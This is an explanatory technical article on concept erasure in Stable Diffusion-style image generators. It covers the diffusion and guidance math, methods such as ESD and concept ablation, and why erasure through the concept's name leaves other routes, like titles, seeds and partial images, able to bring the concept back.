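# Concept erasure in diffusion models, and whether it closes every route to the erased concept

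## How a diffusion model turns a prompt into a picture

Concept erasure means changing a trained image generator, or the procedure for generating images with it, so that it stops producing one chosen thing, such as nudity, an object, a person's face or an artist's style, and otherwise works as before. Much of the research concerns Stable Diffusion, a family of openly released diffusion models. Diffusion models make a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step.

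Van Gogh's style is a common test case for concept erasure. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, adjusted some of the weights of Stable Diffusion until prompts with the painter's name no longer produced pictures in his style, while other artists' styles barely changed. But Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, found starting noise from which erased models closely reproduced Van Gogh images, and Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA*, recovered the style with an empty prompt.

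A picture depends on the wording of the prompt, how strongly the prompt steers the process, the starting noise, the sampling procedure, any partial image the user supplies, the activations inside the network and the network's weights. Each full combination of these is a route to an image. Erasure is complete only if no route leads to the concept, but most methods work on the route that begins with the concept's name.

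### Why developers edit the weights

A developer can use simpler methods to keep a concept out of users' pictures, such as blocking certain prompts or screening the finished images. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-4 Model Card* describes a Safety Checker, supplied with the model, that compares each finished image with a hidden list of unwanted concepts. Such a filter can work on a company's own servers, but it can't do much when the weights are open. As Gandikota and colleagues point out, anyone who has the code and the weights can switch it off and use the unchanged generator.

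Developers can also clean the training data and train the model again, but this takes a lot of compute. Gandikota and colleagues put the training of Stable Diffusion 2.0, on data filtered to remove explicit images, at 150,000 GPU-hours. The filtering only partly worked. On a benchmark of 4,703 prompts, a nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Users also reported worse picture quality. *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (2023) adds that a detector used to clean a dataset passes its own biases on to the model.

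Editing the weights of a finished model takes far less computation than training one. The Van Gogh edit took 1,000 training steps with one image each, while the last stage of training for Stable Diffusion 1.4 alone took 225,000 steps with 2,048 images each. But editing also causes collateral damage, meaning worse images or harm to concepts that the developer meant to keep. *All but One* (2023) argues that early fine-tuning methods considerably reduced the model's generative power, and *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) notes that such edits are hard to reverse after release.

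Weight editing was attractive because it was supposed to keep working after a model's weights were published. Gandikota and colleagues wrote that their method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". That is a strong claim, since a user with the weights also controls every other part of the process that turns a prompt into a picture.

### Adding noise and taking it away

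A diffusion model learns from pictures that its developers have spoiled on purpose. Write z_0 for a clean image and ε for an array of random Gaussian noise of the same size. The noised image at step t is

z_t = √ᾱ_t · z_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ᾱ_t is a fixed number that falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used 1,000 steps. On their schedule the image has a weight of about 0.28 at the halfway point and the noise about 0.96. By the last step the image's weight is around 0.006, so almost nothing of it remains. The formula gives any noise level in one go, with no need to pass through the levels before it.

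Training repeats one small exercise. The training program picks an image with its caption c, a random step t and some random noise ε, and mixes them into z_t. The denoiser, a neural network written ε_θ, receives z_t, t and c and outputs a guess at the noise. The program then adjusts the weights to shrink the squared error:

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

A guess at the noise is also a guess at the clean picture, because z_t is known and the formula above then leaves only z_0 to solve for:

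ẑ_0 = (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ) / √ᾱ_t

*A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) explains that when a network estimates the noise more accurately, it also estimates the picture more accurately.

The noise prediction carries a further piece of information, and erasure methods lean on it heavily. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, give the relation, which in the present notation reads

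ε_θ(z_t, t, c) ≈ −√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ∇ log p(z_t | c)

The gradient on the right is the score. It is the direction in which a small change to the noised image would raise its probability fastest, given the caption. Subtracting predicted noise therefore moves the array towards images that are more probable under that caption. (The relation is approximate. Ho and Salimans caution that an unconstrained network's output need not be the exact gradient of anything.)

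The model contains a function that returns a direction for every combination of noised image, noise level and prompt. Van Gogh's style comes from where those directions lead, not from a folder of his pictures that a developer could delete. An erasure method changes some of the directions, but changing those for prompts containing "Van Gogh" doesn't guarantee that the others will stop leading to his style.

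### The compressed image and the words

Running this process on full-size pixels is slow. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, cite training times of 150 to 1,000 GPU-days for the strongest pixel-based models of the time, with much of that computation going to detail that nobody can see. They first train an encoder, which compresses a picture into a much smaller array called the latent, and a decoder, which turns a latent back into a picture. All the noising and denoising then happens on latents, and the decoder runs only once, at the end. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a picture of 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each becomes a latent of 4 × 64 × 64, which is 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432. From here on, z_0 means the latent of a clean image, and the starting noise is a random array of the same size.

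A text encoder processes the prompt. The first version of Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, this encoder stayed fixed during training, and its full output, a list of vectors for successive parts of the prompt, goes into the denoiser through cross-attention layers.

A cross-attention layer multiplies the denoiser's current features of the image by one learned matrix to get queries Q, one for each position in the picture. It multiplies the text vectors by two other matrices to get keys K and values V. Then it computes

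Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. Each position's query is compared with every key, the softmax turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and the position receives the correspondingly weighted mixture of values. Stable Diffusion has such layers at four resolutions, from 64 × 64 down to 8 × 8, according to *Attend-and-Excite* (2023). The weights have a readable meaning. For a prompt with a cat and a bird, *A-STAR* (2023) shows that the weights for "cat" are high where the cat appears and the weights for "bird" where the bird does.

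The text thus reaches the image through the key and value matrices, a small part of the model, which makes them an obvious place to edit. But Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of a car, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". The contribution of cross-attention depended on the word, while the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to one another, contributed features of a car in both. An edit to the key and value matrices can therefore cut off the word without removing the model's ability to draw the object.

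### Two predictions from one network

A denoiser trained only with captions follows its prompts rather loosely. Ho and Salimans introduced the standard remedy, classifier-free guidance, which requires two predictions at each step: one with the prompt, ε(c), and one without, ε(∅). They trained one network to make both predictions, though they could have trained two. Their models drew pictures from class labels, such as a breed of dog, after training on labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection. Ho and Salimans replaced labels with a blank at random during training, so that the same weights learned both tasks. Blanking 10 or 20 percent of the labels worked about equally well and 50 percent worked worse, so they concluded that the task without labels needs only a small part of the network's capacity.

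Text-to-image models use a caption in place of the label, and the blank can be an empty string, as *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) describes. The last training stage of Stable Diffusion 1.4 dropped 10 percent of the captions, which left about 46 million training examples without one, based on the model card's figures. *Simplex Diffusion Models* (2026) applies the same method to models that generate tokens.

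The prediction with a prompt is the prompted branch and the prediction with an empty prompt is the empty-prompt branch. Guidance combines them:

ε̂ = ε(∅) + w[ε(c) − ε(∅)]

At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at w = 1 only the prompted branch counts. Above 1 the formula exaggerates whatever difference the prompt makes. (Ho and Salimans define w as one less than the value used here.) The example code in the Stable Diffusion model card sets w to 7.5. If the empty-prompt branch predicts 0.20 for one of the 16,384 numbers and the prompted branch predicts 0.24, the guided prediction is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.50. The prompt has then raised the prediction by 0.30 instead of 0.04.

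Guidance affects erasure in at least two ways. First, it multiplies any difference between ε(c) and ε(∅) by w. If an edit makes the two equal for the prompt "Van Gogh", no value of w will bring the style back through that prompt, but if the edit leaves a small gap in the old direction, a larger w enlarges it. Second, guidance uses the empty-prompt branch in every picture. At w = 7.5 the formula equals 7.5 ε(c) − 6.5 ε(∅), whatever the prompt, so an edit to that branch can disturb all guided pictures. Developers therefore have a good reason to leave it unedited, even though it was also trained on Van Gogh's paintings.

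### Starting noise, samplers and inversion

To generate a picture, the sampler draws the starting noise z_T, then repeatedly computes ε̂ and steps to a slightly cleaner latent. In Ho and colleagues' original procedure, every step except the last also adds a little fresh noise. With this method, called stochastic sampling, the same starting noise can produce different pictures.

Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that the fresh noise is optional. Their sampler, DDIM, uses the predicted clean latent ẑ_0, now computed from ε̂, and puts back a smaller dose of the noise it has just predicted:

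z_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · ẑ_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) · ε̂

The steps here involve no randomness, so the same starting noise always gives the same picture if the prompt, guidance and weights are fixed. Both samplers use the same trained network, and whoever runs the model can move between them by changing a single parameter. Song and colleagues also found that runs from the same starting noise produce pictures with the same main features even when the number of steps differs, so the noise determines much of the picture.

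A deterministic sampling process can be run in reverse, from an image back to starting noise from which the model regenerates it. This is called inversion. It has no definite answer with stochastic sampling because, as *Lecture Notes in Probabilistic Diffusion Models* (2023) explains, one cannot determine which starting point a given picture came from. Even with DDIM, the exact step back to z_t requires the noise prediction at z_t, but z_t is the array being computed. Plain inversion uses the prediction at z_{t−1} instead, and the small errors accumulate over the run. More careful versions refine each z_t numerically until the two sides of the equation agree.

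In the ideal case, any image has some starting noise, even if the model didn't generate it, so finding that noise proves little by itself. The finding is meaningful only if random draws would plausibly produce such noise, which is why Rusanovsky and colleagues measured the noise's likelihood as well as the quality of the redrawn picture.

### How researchers score an erasure

Most measurements use a detector, a classifier that decides whether a concept is present in an image. Researchers prompt the erased model with the concept's name and report how often the detector still recognises it. This should be rare, while the same test on concepts they meant to keep should score as high as it did before the edit. The leak rate is the share of images from ordinary sampling in which the detector finds the erased concept. A probe is a test that varies one part of the route, and the recovery rate, which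 many papers call attack success rate, is the share of trials in which a probe brings the concept back. Detector errors affect both rates. A model can have a leak rate near zero and a high recovery rate, because a deliberate search finds cases that random sampling would rarely produce.

Two other numbers measure how much erasure harms the rest of the model's output. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt by comparing CLIP's encodings of the two. Erasure should leave this score steady for prompts unrelated to the erased concept. FID, or Fréchet inception distance, compares a large set of generated images with a set of real ones. An image classifier turns each picture into a list of features, and FID measures the distance between the two sets using the averages and spreads of those features. A lower FID is better.

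FID scores are hard to compare across papers. Ho and colleagues got 3.17 for one model when they compared its output with the training images and 5.24 when they compared it with held-out images. Guidance can change FID much more. In one experiment on small ImageNet pictures, Ho and Salimans raised w from 1.1 to 5, in the notation used here, and FID rose from 1.55 to 26.22 with no change to the weights. An erased model's FID is meaningful only when compared with the original model's, at the same guidance and against the same real images.

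These scores cover only the routes that were tested. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) used several kinds of probe to test seven erasure methods on 13 concepts in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* Some models that withstood adversarial prompts still produced the concept when given part of a picture of it.

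## What complete erasure would mean

If a model withstands adversarial prompts but still completes a partial picture of the concept, whether the concept counts as erased depends on the definition. The definitions in common use are narrow. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a typical one, which requires that after the edit, no prompt containing the concept produces an image that a recognition model labels as the concept, and that prompts for everything else work as before. *TRACE* (2025) also starts from the word for the concept, which it replaces with a neutral token.

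The usual detector score has the same limits. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) defines it as an average over a list of prompts, so it doesn't cover prompts outside the list or changes to anything other than the prompt.

### A bound on every route

A stricter definition starts from the routes themselves. Write a route as a tuple

r = (c, w, π, S, v, a, θ)

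where c is the text input, w the guidance strength, π the distribution that supplies the starting noise, S the sampler, v any partial image from the user, a any change to the activations, and θ the weights. Many runs along the same route will produce the concept with some probability P_r. Erasure is complete to level δ over a set of routes R if

P_r(concept) < δ for every r in R.

The tuple contains a distribution of starting noise, normally the standard Gaussian, because if the starting noise were fixed and the sampler were deterministic, the probability could only be 0 or 1.

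Someone has to choose δ and R, and the choice of R can determine whether any edit could pass. If R allows any weights, no edit can pass, because a user could load the original model. If it allows any partial image, the user could supply a Van Gogh with one corner missing. A usable R therefore has limits, such as a maximum number of further training steps or a maximum share of the picture that the user can supply. Without a stated R, nobody can check the claim that a model "no longer generates Van Gogh's style".

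Testing even a single route takes many images, because P_r is an average over starting noise. *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (2026) reports that, for two erasure methods, the same erased model can suppress or recover the concept depending on the starting noise. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) found the supposedly unlearned concept in nearly 1,000 of 4,000 images, without any adversarial text. If the concept appears in one image in four, a test of five images will miss it about 24 percent of the time.

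### Three prompts and one edit

A made-up example shows how far an edit to one prompt falls short of limiting a concept's probability on every route. Suppose the training captions fall into three groups: c1 contains the artist's name, c2 contains the title of a famous painting, and c3 is everything else. The table gives the probability of the artist's style for each group before and after an edit that sets the probability for c1 to zero.

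| Text input | Share of captions | Original model | After the edit, if probabilities stay consistent | After the edit, as a network may behave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1, artist's name | 1% | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| c2, painting's title | 1% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| c3, all else | 98% | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Empty prompt | – | 0.0199 | 0.0109 | 0.0199 |

The first three rows determine the original model's rate for the empty prompt. The empty-prompt branch learned from pictures in all three groups with their captions blanked out, so ideally it produces the style at the overall rate:

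0.01 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.005 = 0.0199

A probability of 0.0199 means the style appears in about one picture in fifty. The artist's name accounts for 0.009 of that, or 45 percent. The painting's title accounts for 30 percent and the other captions for 25 percent, so more than half of the style's probability does not depend on the name.

After the edit, typing the artist's name no longer produces the style, but typing the painting's title still produces it 60 percent of the time. If R includes the title, that rate alone rules out complete erasure at any useful δ.

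The empty prompt is a subtler problem. In a consistent probability model, the overall rate is always the weighted sum of the rates for the separate captions, so it would have to fall to 0.0109. A denoiser doesn't compute that sum. For a perfectly trained network, the two branches satisfy

ε(z_t, t, ∅) = Σ_c p(c | z_t) · ε(z_t, t, c)

where p(c | z_t) is the probability that the noised picture z_t came with caption c. The identity holds because both branches learned to predict the average noise from the same pictures. Nothing in the network's design enforces it afterwards. An edit can change ε(z_t, t, c1) on the right and leave the left side alone, in which case the empty prompt still gives the style at 0.0199. The branches share their weights, so the edit will probably disturb the empty-prompt branch somewhat, but there is no reason to expect a disturbance of the right size or even in the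 right direction.

*Set You Straight* (2025) describes how fine-tuning often turns the prompted prediction away from the concept until the difference between the prompted and empty-prompt predictions points nearly opposite to its direction in the original model. This can happen even if the empty-prompt prediction doesn't change.

One could instead ask for a low average over all prompts. George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, take this approach. They fix a population of prompts and a score E(x) for how strongly an image x shows the concept. Their ideal erased model is the one closest to the original, subject to an average score of at most δ. The solution is

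p*(x | c) = p(x | c) · exp(−βE(x)) / Z(c)

where β sets the strength of the erasure and Z(c) makes the probabilities sum to one. This definition has a real advantage over a list of forbidden words, because it lowers the probability of pictures that show the style, whichever prompt in the population leads to them. Pictures without the style keep their relative probabilities.

But a low average score can hide a prompt that often produces the style. Let E be 1 when the style is present and 0 otherwise. The average score in the example is then the overall rate, and the original model, at 0.0199, would pass a test with δ = 0.02 before any editing. A stricter δ helps, but it lowers the probability of the style unevenly across prompts, because the formula divides the odds by the same factor for each one. With a factor of 100, the overall rate drops to about 0.001, but the artist's name still produces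 the style with probability 0.083. To bring every prompt below 0.001, the factor would have to be about 9,000. In practice, George and colleagues use a graded score from CLIP, so a real model wouldn't follow these numbers exactly.

### Why some starting noise always works

Complete erasure can only mean that the model has a small probability of producing the concept, because no diffusion model can guarantee that every starting noise will fail to produce it.

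Consider DDIM, the deterministic sampler, with more and more steps of smaller and smaller size. In the limit the latent follows a continuous path

dz/dt = f(z, t)

where f depends on the denoiser's prediction. If f is smooth enough and doesn't grow too fast, exactly one path passes through each point at each noise level. Two different starting arrays can never merge into the same picture, and from any finished latent one can follow the path back to exactly one starting array. The Gaussian distribution has positive density everywhere, so that array is a possible draw. Every latent therefore has a seed, including the latent of every Van Gogh painting.

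The argument doesn't depend on what the network has learned. It applies to the original model, the erased model, a model that never saw a painting and, if f is well behaved, even a network with random weights. A test that all of these networks fail can't measure whether a concept has been erased.

It also rules out δ = 0. The mapping from latents back to starting noise is continuous, so a small region of latents around a Van Gogh comes from a small region of starting noise. The Gaussian gives any such region a nonzero, though possibly tiny, probability.

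Real samplers depart from this ideal because they take a few dozen steps instead of infinitely many, and a large step can map two latents to the same point. The decoder also can't produce every possible image. But these imperfections don't make the standard meaningfully achievable, because a model that met it through rounding or coarse steps would have had hardly anything erased.

A one-number example shows what erasure can achieve. Suppose the starting noise is a single number drawn from a standard Gaussian, and any output above 2 counts as the concept. If the original sampler returns the number unchanged, the concept appears with probability 0.023. If the erased sampler halves the number, the concept appears only when the starting noise is above 4, which has a probability of about 0.00003. Some starting noise still produces each output, but the concept is about 700 times rarer.

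Rusanovsky and colleagues define a model as having forgotten a concept if it can no longer produce it "with a reasonable likelihood". Their test compares the likelihood of the starting noise that produces pictures of the concept with the likelihood of the noise that produces unrelated pictures. Random Gaussian noise for a latent with 16,384 numbers almost always has a length close to 128. If every picture of the concept needed noise of length 150, ordinary sampling would practically never produce one.

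The converse doesn't hold. Almost all random arrays have nearly the same length and so nearly the same density, which means a seed that leads to a Van Gogh can have a typical density even if such seeds are very rare. Rusanovsky and colleagues also found many different seeds for the same picture, and they suggest that full erasure may be intractable. They may be right, but the number of seeds isn't enough to show it, because a set can contain infinitely many seeds and still have a tiny total probability.

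Complete erasure must therefore be defined in terms of the concept's probability or the effort needed to reach it. The two are closely related. In the ideal case that Zhu (2026) considers in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, the minimum effort needed to steer the sampler to a concept equals the negative logarithm of the concept's probability.

### Avoidance and destruction

An edit can make a concept rare through one route but not through others. Lu and colleagues distinguish two mechanisms that would explain this. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit interferes with how the prompt steers the image, but the model can still generate the concept. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes the concept unlikely even without a prompt and leaves the steering intact.

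Bayes' rule makes the distinction precise. It splits the score for a prompt in two:

∇ log p(z_t | c) = ∇ log p(z_t) + ∇ log p(c | z_t)

Destruction changes the first term on the right, which corresponds to the model's prediction with an empty prompt, ε(∅). Avoidance changes the second term, the prompt's influence, which corresponds to the difference ε(c) − ε(∅).

Suppose an edit shifts a prediction by Δ, away from the concept. Under pure avoidance, only the branch prompted with the artist's name shifts. The guidance formula multiplies that branch by w, so at w = 7.5 the guided prediction moves by 7.5Δ. With an empty prompt, it doesn't move. Under pure destruction, the difference between the prompted and unprompted branches stays the same, so both must shift by Δ. The guided prediction then moves by wΔ + (1 − w)Δ = Δ, whatever the guidance strength.

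So guidance greatly strengthens avoidance in the test that researchers usually run, which uses the concept's name and ordinary settings. The same guidance formula makes trying to destroy a concept by editing only the empty-prompt branch backfire. That branch has a negative weight, so shifting it away from the concept pushes every guided picture towards the concept.

In the three-prompt example, the last column is pure avoidance. Dividing the odds of the style by 100 for every prompt comes closer to destruction, because the style becomes rarer across the board, although the artist's name is still the prompt most likely to produce it.

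The two mechanisms should produce different substitutes when a user types the erased name. In *Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues expect avoidance to give a varied mix, because the name no longer guides the model towards anything in particular. After destruction, the name still guides the model towards the old concept, but images of that concept have become improbable. The sampler should therefore repeatedly settle on the same likely neighbour, which they call a memory sink.

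If a method relies on avoidance and leaves the model able to draw the concept, anything that brings the sampler near the concept can bring it back, such as part of a picture or extra noise added during sampling. Destroying that ability should hold up better, but related styles should suffer more, because pictures close to the erased concept are likely to lose probability along with it. When Lu and colleagues increased the strength of an erasure step by step, destructive methods degraded the concept gradually and avoidance methods switched away from it more abruptly. Overall, their tests suggested that most existing methods rely on avoidance.

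The substitutes are weaker evidence than they look because some methods, as George and colleagues note, deliberately map the erased concept to a fixed replacement, or anchor. Such a method could produce the same generic painting for every "Van Gogh" prompt and leave the rest of the model untouched. The output would look like a memory sink even though the mechanism was avoidance. To tell the two apart, an auditor has to test routes that don't use the name.

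### A model that never saw the concept

Many researchers define success by comparison with a model that developers trained from scratch without the unwanted pictures. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, treat this never-trained model as the gold standard and measure an erased model's distance from it with a score called FADE:

FADE = E_{x∼p_n} [log p_n(x | c) / p_e(x | c)] + E_{x∼p_e} [log p_e(x | c) / p_n(x | c)]

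Here p_n and p_e are the probabilities under the never-trained model and the erased model. The first average is over pictures from the never-trained model, and the second is over pictures from the erased one. The score is zero only if both models give the same distribution. Computing exact probabilities for diffusion models takes too much computation, so Cho and colleagues estimate the differences from how well each denoiser predicts the noise in the other model's pictures.

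Comparing erased models with models never trained on the concept reveals differences that classifier scores don't reflect. Cho and colleagues asked models that had never seen Van Gogh's style to paint in it. Across training seeds, these models produced a consistent but wrong style, with a lot of brown and blue and wavy backgrounds. Two erased models that had scored 98 and 100 percent on removal produced pictures with inconsistent styles or hardly any style. The study covered language models as well as image generators, and many of the methods it tested left the model further from the never-trained one than the original had been.

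Lu and colleagues also expect a model to produce a consistent wrong output if the concept has been destroyed. A model that avoids the concept produces varied substitutes, which are a sign that the concept is not simply missing from the model.

Closeness to the never-trained model is different from loss of the concept. George and colleagues report both measures, averaged over three styles. UCE, a method that edits attention weights, had a FADE score of 138, nearly as good as the 130 of their own method, but an automated judge still found the style in 71 percent of its images. MACE, another erasure method, removed the style from essentially all images, but its FADE score was 67,370 and it had nearly lost the ability to draw related styles. A developer could not have decided which model to release from either measure alone.

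A model may produce a concept even if it was never trained on the images targeted for removal. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue that removing data from a model's training is different from suppressing content in its output, and that neither guarantees the other. A developer could remove every copyrighted image of Spiderman and retrain, and the new model might still draw something very like him from the remaining data, which might include photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween. They also show a picture that CommonCanvas, a model trained on Creative Commons images, generated for the prompt "Mickey Mouse". The only pictures of the character in its training data were personal photographs.

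Developers therefore have to judge what to leave out. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer could even remove comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form, which might work but would also lose much else. In the three-prompt example, a developer who drops only the pictures with the artist's name in the caption gets an overall rate of about 0.011, but prompting with the painting's title still produces the style 60 percent of the time. Dropping every picture in the style requires someone to decide which pictures those are, including the imitations and the museum snapshots.

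Retraining only Stable Diffusion's denoiser leaves in place whatever CLIP's text encoder learned from its own training pictures. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by using BERT, an encoder trained only on text, and training the rest of the model from scratch on about nine million photographs. This took 11,432 GPU-hours, even though the dataset was much smaller than Stable Diffusion's. A manual check of 10,000 pictures that had passed their artwork filters still found about 70 with some artwork in them.

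Ren and colleagues then trained a small add-on to this model for each of 17 artists, using 9 to 50 of the artist's paintings. In a user study, 76 percent of participants preferred the add-on's rendering of a style to what Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced with the artist's name in the prompt. The model didn't compose these styles on its own, since the add-on was trained on the paintings. But if R allows further training on a few dozen examples, even a model trained on almost no art will fail the test.

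The model never trained on the concept is therefore more useful as a baseline for each route than as a definition of erasure. If it needs 20 paintings to learn a style, an erased model that needs the same 20 to relearn it shows no sign of leftover knowledge, but one that needs only two probably retains some.

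## Erasing by retraining the denoiser

Many erasure methods train the finished denoiser a little further with a new loss. The loss compares the denoiser's output with a target, but only for the inputs used in training. For other prompts, and for noised images unlike those in training, the result depends on how the change in the weights generalizes. The methods differ mainly in which predictions their losses cover.

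### From a probability to a training target

Gandikota and colleagues published one of the first of these methods in 2023 and named it ESD, for Erased Stable Diffusion. It is still in wide use: *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) describes the ESD loss as the main erasure term in many fine-tuning methods. ESD needs no pictures, only the concept's name, c. The derivation starts with a new distribution, in which a picture becomes less likely the more strongly it suggests that name:

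p_new(x) ∝ p(x) / p(c | x)^η

Here p(x) is the probability of picture x under the original model with no prompt, p(c | x) is the probability that such a picture has the caption c, and η sets the strength of the erasure. Bayes' rule replaces p(c | x) with p(x | c) · p(c) / p(x). Taking the gradient of the logarithm then removes p(c), which is the same for every picture, and leaves

∇ log p_new(x) = ∇ log p(x) − η[∇ log p(x | c) − ∇ log p(x)]

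Each gradient is a score, and the denoiser's predictions equal the scores up to a shared factor. The same combination of predictions therefore gives the training target:

target = ε*(∅) − η[ε*(c) − ε*(∅)]

The asterisk marks predictions from the original model. This is the guidance formula with w = −η, so the target reverses the prompt's effect where ordinary guidance exaggerates it. (The step from scores to predictions is exact only for clean images. With noise added, combining two scores no longer gives the score of the noised new distribution.)

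Training uses two copies of the denoiser. One stays frozen and acts as the teacher. At each step, the other copy partly denoises a random array with the prompt c, and the teacher predicts the noise in the result twice, with the prompt and without. The training program combines the two predictions into the target and adjusts the second copy to reduce

L = ‖ε_θ(c) − target‖²

The teacher has to stay frozen. If it changed along with the student, the style's name would soon steer the teacher's output away from the style, and training the student to reverse that effect would push the student back towards the style.

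In the earlier numerical example, the empty-prompt branch predicted 0.20 and the prompted branch 0.24. With η = 1, the target for the prompted branch is 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16. At a guidance of 7.5, the guided prediction becomes 0.20 − 7.5 × 0.04 = −0.10, compared with 0.50 from the original model.

In this derivation, p_new describes what the model should generate without a prompt, but the loss trains only the prompted branch to follow it.

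In the three-prompt example, the original model's odds of producing the style are 9 to 1 with the artist's name and about 1 to 49 with the empty prompt, so the name multiplies the odds by about 443. At η = 1, the target divides the empty-prompt odds by 443, which brings the odds under the artist's name to about 1 in 22,000. (This assumes that the name affects how common the style is but not which pictures in the style appear.) If the sampler then applies a guidance scale of 7.5, the calculated odds fall below 1 in 10²¹.

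The loss has no term for the painting's title or the empty prompt, so the model's outputs for them change only as a side effect. *CRCE* (2025) similarly criticizes ESD for dealing with the named concept while ignoring both related and unrelated ones.

The training images also have a gap, because they come from the copy that is losing the concept. Early in training, many of them are half-finished Van Goghs, but once the erasure starts to work they should be half-finished pictures of something else. Later steps therefore include few noised images in which the style is already visible, which is the kind of image the model receives when a user supplies part of a painting.

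### Which layers to retrain

ESD has two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the text reaches the image, and ESD-u changes only the other layers. The "u" stands for "unconditional" because those layers don't take the text as input. It doesn't refer to the empty-prompt branch, and both versions use the same loss on the prompted branch.

Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x for erasing artists. When they erased Van Gogh with ESD-u, other artists' pictures also lost some of their resemblance to his, while ESD-x had little effect unless the prompt named him. They tested ESD-x on five modern artists and artistic series by asking 13 participants to rate from 1 to 5 how confident they were that a picture came from the same artist as five real works. Other real works by the artist averaged 3.85, real works by a similar artist 3.16, and the original model's imitations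 3.21. Imitations made after erasure averaged 1.12, far below the real works by a similar artist. This fits a training target that steers the model away from the style instead of only making it ignore the name.

For nudity they preferred ESD-u, because many prompts that produce nude images don't mention nudity. On the nudity benchmark described earlier, ESD-u cut the number of flagged images from 796 to 134. It did less well at erasing whole classes of object. In ten models, each with one class erased, an image classifier recognised the erased class in 12.6 percent of pictures on average, down from 78.2 percent. Recognition of the other nine classes fell from 78.2 to 63.2 percent. Results varied widely between classes. The French horn was recognised in only 0.4 percent of pictures, but recognition of the other classes in that model dropped to 49.4 percent. Churches were still recognised in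 54.2 percent of pictures, and in some cases the edit had removed little more than the crosses.

A larger η helped less than the formula suggests. In the three-prompt example, raising η from 1 to 3 would cut the odds under the artist's name from 1 in 22,000 to about 1 in 4 billion. In the nudity test, the same change raised the reduction from 83 to 88 percent, and η = 10 raised it to 92 percent. The loss of accuracy on unrelated objects grew from 7 percent at η = 1 to 14 percent at η = 3 and 34 percent at η = 10. One likely reason for the small gains is that η strengthens the target for the concept's name, while most of the remaining failures come from prompts that don't contain the name. *Obliviate* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in image generators that produce a picture token by token.

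*Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) questions whether erasing nudity requires retraining the layers outside cross-attention. It speculates that the weak point is the negatively guided target itself, because methods that apply negative guidance during sampling also struggle to reduce nudity beyond a certain point. Either explanation would account for ESD-x's poor performance on nudity.

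### Giving the name another meaning

ESD specifies what to move away from and leaves open what should appear instead. Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, chose the replacement in advance. They map the concept to a broader anchor, such as "painting" for Van Gogh or "cat" for Grumpy Cat, an internet-famous cat. If a is a prompt for the anchor and c is the same prompt with the concept added, the loss is essentially

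L = ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, a) − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

Training holds the prediction for "painting" fixed and moves the prediction for "Van Gogh painting" towards it. Kumari and colleagues derived this objective from the goal of making the two distributions of pictures match. They also tried a simpler version, which trains the model in the ordinary way on pictures of the anchor captioned with the concept's name, but it learned more slowly and did no better.

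For each concept, the researchers used about 200 prompts and 1,000 pictures that the original model had generated for the anchor, and the edit took around five minutes. They compared changes to three parts of the model: the key and value matrices in cross-attention, the embedding of the concept's words in the text encoder, and the whole denoiser. Changing only the embedding worked about as well when the concept's name was spelled correctly, but a small misspelling brought the concept back. Changing the whole denoiser worked best against memorised pictures, which are near-copies of training images. Across eight such images, the share of outputs that closely matched the original fell from 60.1 to 0.3 percent.

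In the three-prompt example, a generic painting prompt belongs to the "all else" group, where the style has a probability of 0.005. If the artist's name comes to mean the same as that prompt, about one in 200 pictures generated from the name will have the style. This is far more than ESD's target allows, but arguably closer to the output of a model for which the name had no meaning.

The painting's title is again outside the loss, and here the example matches a real result. After Kumari and colleagues had removed Van Gogh, their model still painted *The Starry Night* when they prompted it with the title. They note that a developer who finds such a case can erase the title as well, but that makes the erasure depend on somebody finding every title. (Adversarially trained erasers automate part of this search by looking for prompts that still work during training.)

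The choice of training pictures also seems to matter. The standard version computes its loss on noised pictures of the anchor, so it never trains on a picture in Van Gogh's style. When Kumari and colleagues used pictures of the concept instead, the results were slightly better for styles and worse for objects. In their samples, this version also removed some famous paintings that had survived the standard one. A few samples can't establish a rule, but the result makes sense, because training on the style's own pictures changes the model's predictions on the kind of noised pictures it reaches when prompted with a painting's title.

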